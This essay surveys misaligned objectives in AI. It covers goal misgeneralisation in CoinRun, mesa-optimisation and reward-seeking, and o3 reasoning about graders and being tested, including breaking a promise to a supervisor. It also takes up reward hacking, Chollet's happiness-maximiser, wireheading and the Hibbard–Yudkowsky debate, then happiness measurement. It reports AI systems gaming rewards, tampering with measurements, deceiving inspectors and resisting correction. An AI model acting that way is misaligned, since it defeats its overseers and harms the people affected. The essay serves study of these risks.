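| Best formula with one weight each for area and age | 14 | Approximation, 4 |
| Best fit to the recorded sales | 17 | Estimation, 3 |
| Formula that training actually produces | 18 | Optimisation, 1 |

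Even the best function has some loss, because houses of the same size and age sell for different prices. Approximation error comes from the architecture. The house formula, for example, can't make the effect of area on price depend on age. Estimation error comes from limited data. If the old houses in a small sample happen to have sea views, the best fit to the sample will overvalue old houses elsewhere. Optimisation error occurs when training stops before it reaches the best fit, as when gradient descent reached 2.97 instead of 3.

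Larger models, more data and longer training can reduce these errors, but in practice none of them falls to zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that the assumption is almost certainly false for any real model. Their claim that none of the three errors can be negative isn't quite right, because a formula that stops short of the best fit to a sample sometimes does better on new houses, which makes the optimisation error negative. The total still can't be negative, so their conclusion holds.

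The conclusion is modest, though, because a model that misvalued one house by a single euro would also violate the assumption. Estimation error matters more than the other errors because it changes the target of training. For example, a model that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may learn to associate insects with leaves, then fail when an insect sits on an unusual background. More training on the same photographs would not correct this.

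### From small errors to a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues also argue that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They treat training errors and the gap between the written objective and what developers want together as a discrepancy between a proxy and a goal. Under Goodhart's law, further optimisation eventually does harm if very large discrepancies are more common than very large gains in the goal.

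Nobody can check whether they are, because that would require a formula for what people want. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a "plausible default", since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. They add that systems that can act on their own would tend to gather resources and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal. In their view, people might therefore be unable to reverse a failure. Developers can't find the breaking point in advance, so they should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict the model's capacity.

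Small average errors don't support this conclusion by themselves. In the earlier example of 10,000 policies, ten very large errors caused the harm. The same total error spread evenly over all the policies would have caused no harm. The proposed limits would also tend to increase the average error on the objective, because stopping early adds optimisation error and a smaller model has more approximation error.

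The argument therefore depends on the largest errors, and there is little evidence about those. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, though light tails aren't always safer. Not knowing how large the errors can get is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are large. It's also impossible to say how wide the safety margin should be without knowing where the breaking point is.

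### The agent that ran past the coin

Loss of control would require a system that is competent but aims at the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced harmless examples of this in video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

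The reward function was correct, since it would have given a reward of 10 for reaching the coin anywhere. But during training, going to the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In reward hacking, by contrast, the system scores well on the stated objective.

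An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, so its score alone can make it look fairly good at finding coins. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

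More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. But designers can only vary the training in this way if they know which coincidence to remove. If life satisfaction always rose with income during training, a system meant to raise satisfaction might learn to raise income instead, and its designers might not notice until the two stopped rising together.

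Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with preferring either yellow things or lines, so the choice depended on the biases of the network and its training.

The CoinRun system's actor and critic learned different wrong goals. In training, the actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept running right all 114 times it got that far.

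### Can a system acquire an objective of its own?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is good for from what it is trying to do. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it isn't trying to do anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. If gradient descent produces a network that does this, they call the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta") and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

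Designers don't choose the mesa-objective directly. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. If its mesa-objective is to reach red things, it scores perfectly until it enters a maze where the door is blue and something else is red.

A network doesn't need to search if it can rely on ready-made rules. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when searching would be better. Training has a total effort P to spend and must prepare the network for N kinds of situation. Giving the network the ability to apply a search effort of x to whatever situation it meets costs f(x), and the rest of P goes into rules:

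effort applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search ability uses up 20 of it, so x can't exceed 50. With 10 kinds of situation, putting everything into rules provides 100 units of effort for each kind, compared with 50 from search. With 100 kinds, rules provide only 10 units for each, while search still provides 50. Rules are therefore enough for noughts and crosses, but a system that acts in the real world might benefit from search. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model rests on questionable assumptions.

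The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right doesn't require any search over plans, so it isn't evidence of mesa-optimisation. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can happen without mesa-optimisation.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against a different idea, that trained agents will mainly want reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person presses a button that delivers reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no learned motive to press it. It may even avoid pressing it, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of tidying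 up.

Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. He points out that if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, so the same reasoning would imply that the agent must want to reach red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without making it people's aim. Some theorems guarantee that learning leads to the policy with the highest reward, but their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

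Hubinger and colleagues also use the example of evolution, and they agree with Turner that a system's goal can differ from its reward. They disagree with him mostly about what designers should do. Hubinger and colleagues divide the task into outer alignment, which makes the written objective match the designers' intentions, and inner alignment, which makes any mesa-objective match the written one. Turner thinks designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise, because training won't produce a system that maximises it, and should instead choose rewards based on the habits of thought those rewards build. If inner alignment succeeded but the written objective was only nearly right, the problems described in the previous section would apply in full.

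Turner allows that training on a very wide range of tasks might be an exception. Thinking about reward might help with every task, while each particular skill helps with only a few, so training might strengthen reward-focused thinking most consistently. He also hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

### Do language models seek reward?

A language model's pretraining data includes text about rewards, tests and graders, so later training can strengthen the model's thoughts about them. Cheating alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a model that copies a test's expected answers into its code may simply have learned a trick that worked.

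The model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. As training continued, the model reasoned more about how its answers might be graded or monitored. The share of alignment tests in which it remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though training had not included such tests. Reasoning about grading and monitoring also increased in tasks where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

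Talking about a grader isn't the same as obeying one, however. In one test the model reasoned more and more about what would earn a reward, but its rate of misconduct ended up close to where it started. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed a model's beliefs about the grader and measured the effect on its behaviour. They trained two copies of the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in the programming language Python) while the company's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

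grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the leaders prefer them

If the copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the leaders' preference would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow across versions of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, again before safety training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leaders, stayed near zero, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, before and after it was trained to reward hack. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

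One test of honesty showed the same pattern. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version of o3 than in the early one.

These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader, but they don't fully refute Turner. Writing loops in the grader's preferred style doesn't meet his definition of a reward optimiser, since the code works either way. Højmark and colleagues give another example that comes closer. A user asked a model for a random odd number, a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

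It is also unclear whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Asking the model may not resolve this. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that nearly any question touching on reward set off long reasoning about what the questioners wanted the model to think, and this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

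Even a model that seeks reward acts on its beliefs about what a grader wants, rather than pursuing the formula in its training code. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

### The same reward with a different result

Training on a reward can also change behaviour that the reward never measured. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports that a model that learned to exploit its rewards began to misbehave in other ways too. Telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted reduced this other misbehaviour although the reward stayed the same, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward alone.

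Misconduct doesn't always spread like this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on the training versions of o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. But o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that part of training, so it had little misconduct to generalise from.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar change of wording on models that learned by imitating example answers instead of from rewards. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, on programming problems whose example answers all cheated by returning the value that a visible test expected. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt, such as one asking for code that works only on the given test. They then tested the models on new problems without the instruction.

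The example answers were the same in both cases, but the models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, probably because they still learned correct syntax and how to follow requests. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

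A likely explanation is that when a model already cheats on request, training does less to make it cheat in general. The mathematics of cross-entropy supports this. For a yes-or-no choice, the push towards the example answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. If the instruction raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training changes the model less.

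In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen-2-7B. None of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they still worked in training, so how strongly an instruction produces the behaviour beforehand can't be the whole explanation.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced this habit, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misconduct instead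 of removing it, so that something in the context can trigger it again.

A model can also learn bad habits from good answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner found that a model could become more inclined to reward hack even when every outcome in its training was correctly labelled. They used a form of context distillation, which trains a model under one prompt on answers written under another. In their data, half of the written reasoning mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model may have picked up this preoccupation with tests from the reasoning, as the labels assessed only the final answers.

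## What would a system told to maximise human happiness do?

A system with unlimited power could raise average happiness by killing the people who lower the average or who take too much effort to please. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, and Matthew Watson use this example in the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) to teach beginners to choose a loss function carefully. They ask readers to imagine a "stupid, omnipotent AI" trained by stochastic gradient descent with the objective "Maximize the average well-being of all humans alive". The easiest way to score well might be to kill all but a few people and look after the survivors, because the average doesn't depend on how many people are left.

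The example has hardly changed since the early editions of the book, which Manning first published in 2017. Lecture slides from Telkom University quote an older version whose objective begins with "maximizing" instead of "Maximize". After the example, Chollet and Watson warn that all neural networks are "just as ruthless" in lowering their loss.

### Five people

Suppose a society has five people, who rate their happiness at 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. The table shows the effect of four actions on the average and the total, with the highest figure in each column in bold.

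| Action | Ratings afterwards | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 5.6 | 28 |
| Raise everyone by 1 | 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Remove the three least happy | 9, 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Add forty people at 1 | 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 and forty ratings of 1 | 1.5 | **68** |
| Force every reading to 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | **10** | 50 |

Suppose five people's happiness is measured on a scale that goes up to 10. A system that maximises the average would force every reading to 10 or, if it couldn't, remove the three least happy people. A system that maximises the total would add forty people who are barely happy, because that would bring the total to 68, while five readings of 10 would total only 50. The designers presumably wanted the system to raise everyone's reading by 1, but that isn't the best option under either objective.

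Killing people raises average happiness in two ways. First, removing anyone below the average raises it even if nobody else becomes happier. Removing the person at 2 raises the average from 5.6 to 6.5, and repeating this leaves one person at 9. Second, in Chollet's version, having fewer people reduces the effort needed to raise the average. Raising all five people by 1 takes five points of improvement, and bringing them all to 10 takes 22. Once only the two happiest people are left, bringing both to 10 takes four points.

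A designer could repair this part of the objective by always dividing by the original five and counting a dead person as zero. Removing three people would then score 3.2, adding forty would leave the score at 5.6, and raising everyone by 1 would still score 6.6. But forcing the readings would still score 10. The repair would also need a rule for ordinary births. Eckersley points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about objectives of this kind.

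The arithmetic holds for anyone who applies these formulas, including a government ministry. The rest of Chollet's story is a set of assumptions: the system can do anything, its formula never changes, it considers actions that its designers didn't think of, and it carries out whichever action scores best.

### Four routes to a high score

A system could raise measured happiness in at least four ways that most designers would not want. One is to change who exists, by removing unhappy people or creating people who are easy to please.

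Another route is to change people's brains directly, with drugs or electrodes. This is known as wireheading, and the idea goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Unlike the other routes, it might really produce the feeling the designers asked for. Anyone who objects to a society of contented people with electrodes in their heads has to believe that something besides the feeling matters.

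Wireheading also has a second meaning, in which the system stimulates itself. If its reward arrives as a signal from a happiness meter, the system can take over the signal and ignore people. Soares (2015) writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a sufficiently intelligent system trained this way would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control of its reward channel. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. The usual proposed solution is to define the objective over states of the world instead of incoming signals.

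The system can also change the measurement instead of changing people. It might alter the records, frighten people into reporting that they are happy, or show inspectors only what they want to see. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme case, a world that looks better the longer someone examines it. The AI hides the suffering there in details too complex for any human to examine.

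Finally, the system can change what people want. Someone who wanted a house with a garden but got a flat might rate her life at 5. If the system persuades her that she never cared about gardens, she might rate the same life at 8. This is the hardest route to rule out, because education, advertising and friendship also change what people want, and people are sometimes grateful for it.

The five readings of 10 in the last row of the table could come from any of the last three routes: electrodes, false records or people who have stopped hoping for anything better.

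### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's criticism

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training machines on human happiness well before Chollet's example appeared. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling such machines by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more powerful machines as their source of reward. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness so they could plan for the long term.

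In the same article, Hibbard warned against reducing the machines' values to a single number such as average happiness, because this might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on whichever one needs her. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* repeats both points, but neither article expresses the mother's love as a formula. Writing one is difficult because the standard reward update multiplies a slope by a single number. One could try maximising the score of the least happy person. In the society of five, raising everyone by 1 lifts the lowest score from 2 to 3, but removing the three least happy people lifts it to 7.

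Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a different criticism on a mailing list in May 2003, arguing that a happiness drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's recogniser. The machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that equated happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. Babies, he argued, start with simple values such as warmth and milk and come to love their mothers. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had no wish to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

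Hibbard's comparison with babies is somewhat persuasive. Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it also implies that a learner can end up caring about something other than the reward signal. But Hibbard's example of his wife shows only that he cares about her as well as the sound, not that a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about her. He made a stronger point when he added that Yudkowsky's argument could be used against any definition of values tied to something observable.

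The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called this contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that nobody hands the AI its code to check for mistakes, because the AI is the code. If training has produced a recogniser that counts the tiny pictures as smiles, more intelligence only helps the machine make more of them.

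In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and deciding which category they belong to. A machine can detect the difference between a molecular smiley face and a human face, but whether the smiley face counts as a smile depends on what the trainers wanted, and the training examples may not determine that. For example, a picture made of four squares, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. If a trainer labels eight of the versions, 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting still agree with every label. Which one the machine learns depends on its own biases, much as gradient descent and sign gradient descent found different weights for the same training example.

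In practice, training an image recogniser doesn't produce a random one of all these possibilities, and the result usually does well on new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Yudkowsky is concerned about cases unlike anything in the training data. He illustrates this with a story, which he admits may not be true, about an army network that learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a better example because Langosco and colleagues observed it.

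Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect smile detector wouldn't be enough, because a powerful machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had modified his proposal so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

Hibbard never accepted the smiley-face argument, but he later conceded that his proposal contained another error. He wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI would modify people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". Even a machine that understands happiness very well could change what people want in this way.

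As a remedy, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another. Suppose the system changes people so that they would rate an empty life at 10. People today might rate the same life at 2, and if the objective uses their judgement, the system gains nothing from the change. But people's values also change for good reasons. An objective based on the values of 1800 would have counted many later reforms as losses, so Hibbard also has to consider how an AI should adapt as humanity changes.

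### Perverse instantiation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term "perverse instantiation" for outcomes like these, which satisfy a goal as written but defeat the purpose of the people who wrote it. Soares, who takes the term from Bostrom, argues that they happen because the goal leaves out some of the things that matter, not because the system deliberately misreads its instructions.

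Soares describes possible worlds by three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size and their average moral worth. Until now, nearly all such objects have been people, so a high count has come with normal size and full moral worth. Hibbard's reward depends only on the count. With 70 tonnes of material, a system could make 1,000 figures weighing 70 kilograms each, or 70 million weighing one gram each. The second option would get the higher reward, even though the smallest machine that can imitate a smile is unlikely to have much moral worth.

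Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about omitted features describe the same mechanism, but they depend on the features competing for limited resources. Here they compete for material, because each larger figure uses material that could have made thousands of small ones. A system that could not build figures and could only decide how to spend a health budget would face other trade-offs, some of which might favour people.

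### Would the system know what people meant?

Soares agrees that a machine able to reorganise the world would surely understand that nobody who asks for more happiness wants a massacre. But he argues that a system could know exactly what its designers intended and still have no motive to do it. In the same way, people have learned that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that they should give up contraception.

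This answer is good if the system maximises a fixed formula, but less convincing if designers can make the system's understanding part of the objective. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that people who spend a long time together learn what the others value, so machines much more intelligent than people should also be able to learn what people value. This prediction has held up fairly well, since today's language models can explain what is wrong with Chollet's objective even though nobody has written them a definition of well-being.

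Soares considered a similar possibility in 2015, that a system that models people well enough might already contain the information that they care more about whether happy-looking things have brains than about the direction of the wind. In his view, the remaining problem is to design the system to use this information in the right way.

*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) separates two claims that people often confuse in this argument. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without hostility, because it doesn't care about some of the things they care about. The Difficulty Thesis is that it's very hard to make an AI care about the right things, even for designers who try. Chollet's example supports only the Indifference Thesis. It describes designers who chose an obviously bad objective, so it isn't evidence of how well more careful designers would do.

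### Would constraints block the bad routes?

Designers could forbid the worst actions, but this seems to work in the society of five only because the table lists just four actions. If they forbid tampering with readings, the system that maximises the average removes three people. If they also forbid killing, its best remaining action is to raise everyone's happiness by 1. A real system would have other options. It might discourage unhappy people from having children or hold its surveys on sunny Saturdays, and rules against killing or altering records would not prevent either.

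Soares makes the same argument about Hibbard's machine. If it would build imitation people, its designers can require real ones. If it would then drug the real people, the designers can forbid drugs, but it might act on the brain's pleasure centres instead. Each rule blocks one route to a higher count, but the objective is unchanged, so the system takes the nearest route still open. Soares thinks it would be unwise to build a system that keeps searching for such routes, even if its designers expect it to find none.

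His evidence that designers can overlook a route is a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A very simple algorithm, far short of superintelligence, can therefore find an unexpected solution, but only if it can try things its designers never considered. In this case, the real circuit board had features that an abstract model would have left out.

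Constraints are more promising if they limit what a system can do. A system that can only set bus timetables can't put electrodes in anybody's head, even if doing so would raise its score. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting capabilities, and Soares mentions systems that optimise less hard as a promising area of research. But the same limits also block many good ways of making people happier.

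### Would anyone give one system so much power?

No government is likely to hand over all its powers to an untested machine. Chollet has expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly make themselves far more capable, so "omnipotent" in his example is hardly a forecast. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to those doubts, argues that scientific progress has been accelerating because each advance provides better tools for the next. But faster progress would not by itself put one system in charge of everything.

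In 2001 Hibbard thought that economics might concentrate services based on intelligent machines in one or a few very large minds in contact with everyone. He relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. Two separate networks of n people are then worth 2n² together, but a single network of 2n people is worth 4n², so merging doubles the value. The law is only a rule of thumb, though, and it assumes that every possible connection is equally valuable. Most people have little use for a connection to most strangers, so the gain from merging is smaller.

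His 2014 book gives a more plausible account, in which nobody decides to hand over power. An imaginary company called Omniscience supplies everyone with an electronic companion, and its central AI learns a model of society too complicated for any human to follow. The chief executive can no longer judge the AI's individual decisions, so he tells it to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would still respect social norms, but the AI would break them whenever it could avoid the legal consequences. The objective here is profit, but a minister who could no longer follow a happiness system's reasons might also stop trying to judge its individual decisions.

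Some of the routes also require much less power than others. Killing most of humanity takes something close to omnipotence, while influencing survey answers takes only some control over the survey or over what people read beforehand. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender could only choose articles, but it still changed its readers' interests.

### Would training produce such a system?

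Evidence that trained systems do not always pursue their objectives counts against reading Chollet's warning literally. A system trained to maximise happiness might learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. The best reply is that this would make people little safer, because a powerful system with some other goal may treat them no better than one that maximises happiness, and its designers would know even less about what to expect.

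Chollet's example also combines two ways of finding an action, learning from rewards and searching through simulated outcomes. Training from rewards can strengthen only actions that the system has tried, and no system will have tried killing most of humanity during training. To find that plan, a system would need to simulate outcomes it had never experienced and compare their scores. Either training would have to produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, with an internal objective that matched the written one, or engineers would have to build the search in directly. Hibbard's original design did include machines that predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

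Without such planning, a system is more likely to find the milder routes, because it can discover them gradually. Suppose it writes the letter that accompanies a yearly happiness survey, and versions that mention a recent tax cut bring in answers averaging 0.1 points higher than versions that don't. The standard reward update would make the system more likely to mention the tax cut. If it kept trying new wordings and found another gain of 0.1 each year, the average would rise by half a point in five years, even though nobody's life had improved and neither the system nor anyone else had planned to mislead people.

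## Can the happiness of many people be measured and added up?

A system can maximise a society's happiness only if somebody turns each person's happiness into a number and combines the numbers into one score. Researchers usually get the numbers from surveys that have people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *The comparability of subjective scales*, adding up these answers requires that people use the scale linearly, so that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and that a 7 means the same thing whoever gives it.

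### How large are the steps?

Suppose a survey offers three answers: 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Everyone in one town answers 2, while in another town half answer 1 and half answer 3. The table shows each town's average for three ways of valuing the answers.

| Value of the three answers | Everyone answers 2 | Half answer 1, half answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
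| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | **5.5** |
| 1, 9, 10 | **9** | 5.5 |

If the answers are ordinal, they only rank levels of happiness, so all three rows fit the survey equally well and nobody can say which town is happier. If the answers are cardinal, they also measure how far apart those levels are, so the towns have a true ranking.

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this problem affects nearly every comparison of average happiness between groups, including ones that look safe. In a draft of the paper, Bond and Lang (2016) give an example in which group B seems happier than group A because it has more people at the top of the scale and fewer at the bottom.

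| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

But each answer covers a range of feelings, so the people who answer "not too happy" aren't all equally unhappy. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1. The curve that fits group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.59, and the curve that fits group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because B is more spread out, its least happy 13% are worse off than the least happy 13% of A.

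If happiness is ordinal, a researcher may replace each level X with −e^(−2X), which keeps everyone in the same order but gives more weight to differences among unhappy people. A fall from 0 to −1 then counts about seven times as much as a fall from 1 to 0. The new averages are about −0.74 for A and −0.76 for B, so A is now the happier group. Bond and Lang prove that some conversion of this kind reverses the ranking whenever the two curves have different spreads, as they almost always do in large samples.

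Their argument doesn't depend on people lying or misjudging their feelings. It would apply even to a perfect survey if levels of happiness could only be ranked. Researchers could set the distances between points on the scale by tying it to an outcome such as the risk of suicide, but a different outcome might give different distances.

### Evidence that people use the scale almost linearly

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the choice between "ordinal" and "cardinal" is too narrow, and that researchers should ask how close to cardinal the answers are. In a related reply to Bond and Lang, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) argues that most results would reverse only if people used the scale in a strongly non-linear way, which they probably don't.

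Some of the evidence comes from what people do after they answer a survey. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. It tested whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 cases, a single satisfaction score predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social variables, such as income and education, though often by a small margin. For separations in Germany, the model with the satisfaction score accounted for 15.4% of the variation, compared with 15.1% for the model with the other variables.

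The shape of the relationship matters more for adding up scores. The probability of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose, which would be surprising if some steps on the scale were far larger than others. But this reasoning assumes that the probability of leaving depends linearly on true satisfaction, which nobody can check separately. Bond and Lang had already pointed out that school test scores predict later wages, even though researchers agree that test scores are ordinal.

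Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied the use of the scale more directly, with 1,268 adults in the United Kingdom. They measured its unevenness as

C = standard deviation of the gaps between answers / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. For the values 1, 2 and 10 in the earlier table, C is 0.78.

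Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated C in four ways. They told half the participants to treat the life-satisfaction scale as linear and compared their answers with everyone else's. They also asked people to rate their height and weight from 0 to 10 and later state them in ordinary units, and to move sliders to show how large they considered each gap on the scale. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, so people depart only mildly from linear use. But the methods gave different results for which gaps were wider, so researchers can't simply correct for the uneven gaps.

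They then recalculated 28,513 estimates from 72 economics papers on well-being. If any set of values that preserves the order is acceptable, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so something that seemed to raise well-being would seem to lower it. With C limited to 0.15, this falls to 18%. Among the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none changed sign under that limit.

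This is a good answer to the claim that happiness surveys can't show even the direction of an effect. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to maximise total happiness, because even mild unevenness could change the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income by a factor of ten. An optimiser with a limited budget would need this trade-off to choose between creating jobs and cutting taxes.

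These tests also don't show whether one person's 7 means the same as another's, because Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Kaiser and Oswald's main models don't show this either, because they compare each person's satisfaction with that person's own average. Bond and Lang found reason for doubt in data on disabled and non-disabled people, which were incompatible with the combined assumption that both groups used the scale in the same way and that happiness followed a bell curve or a simple transformation of one.

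### What happens when the answers have consequences

A reliable happiness survey may stop being reliable once a government tries to raise the score, an example of Goodhart's law. In *Happiness and public choice*, Frey and Stutzer (2010) accept survey answers as a satisfactory measure of individual welfare for many purposes, but warn that people would "play the system" if those answers guided policy.

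*Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how people could misreport their happiness for political reasons. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government might report less happiness than she feels to punish it, and a right-wing voter might report more. Nobody can catch them, because nobody else can observe how happy they are. Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out in a large sample, but deliberate misreports don't if one side is larger or more dishonest.

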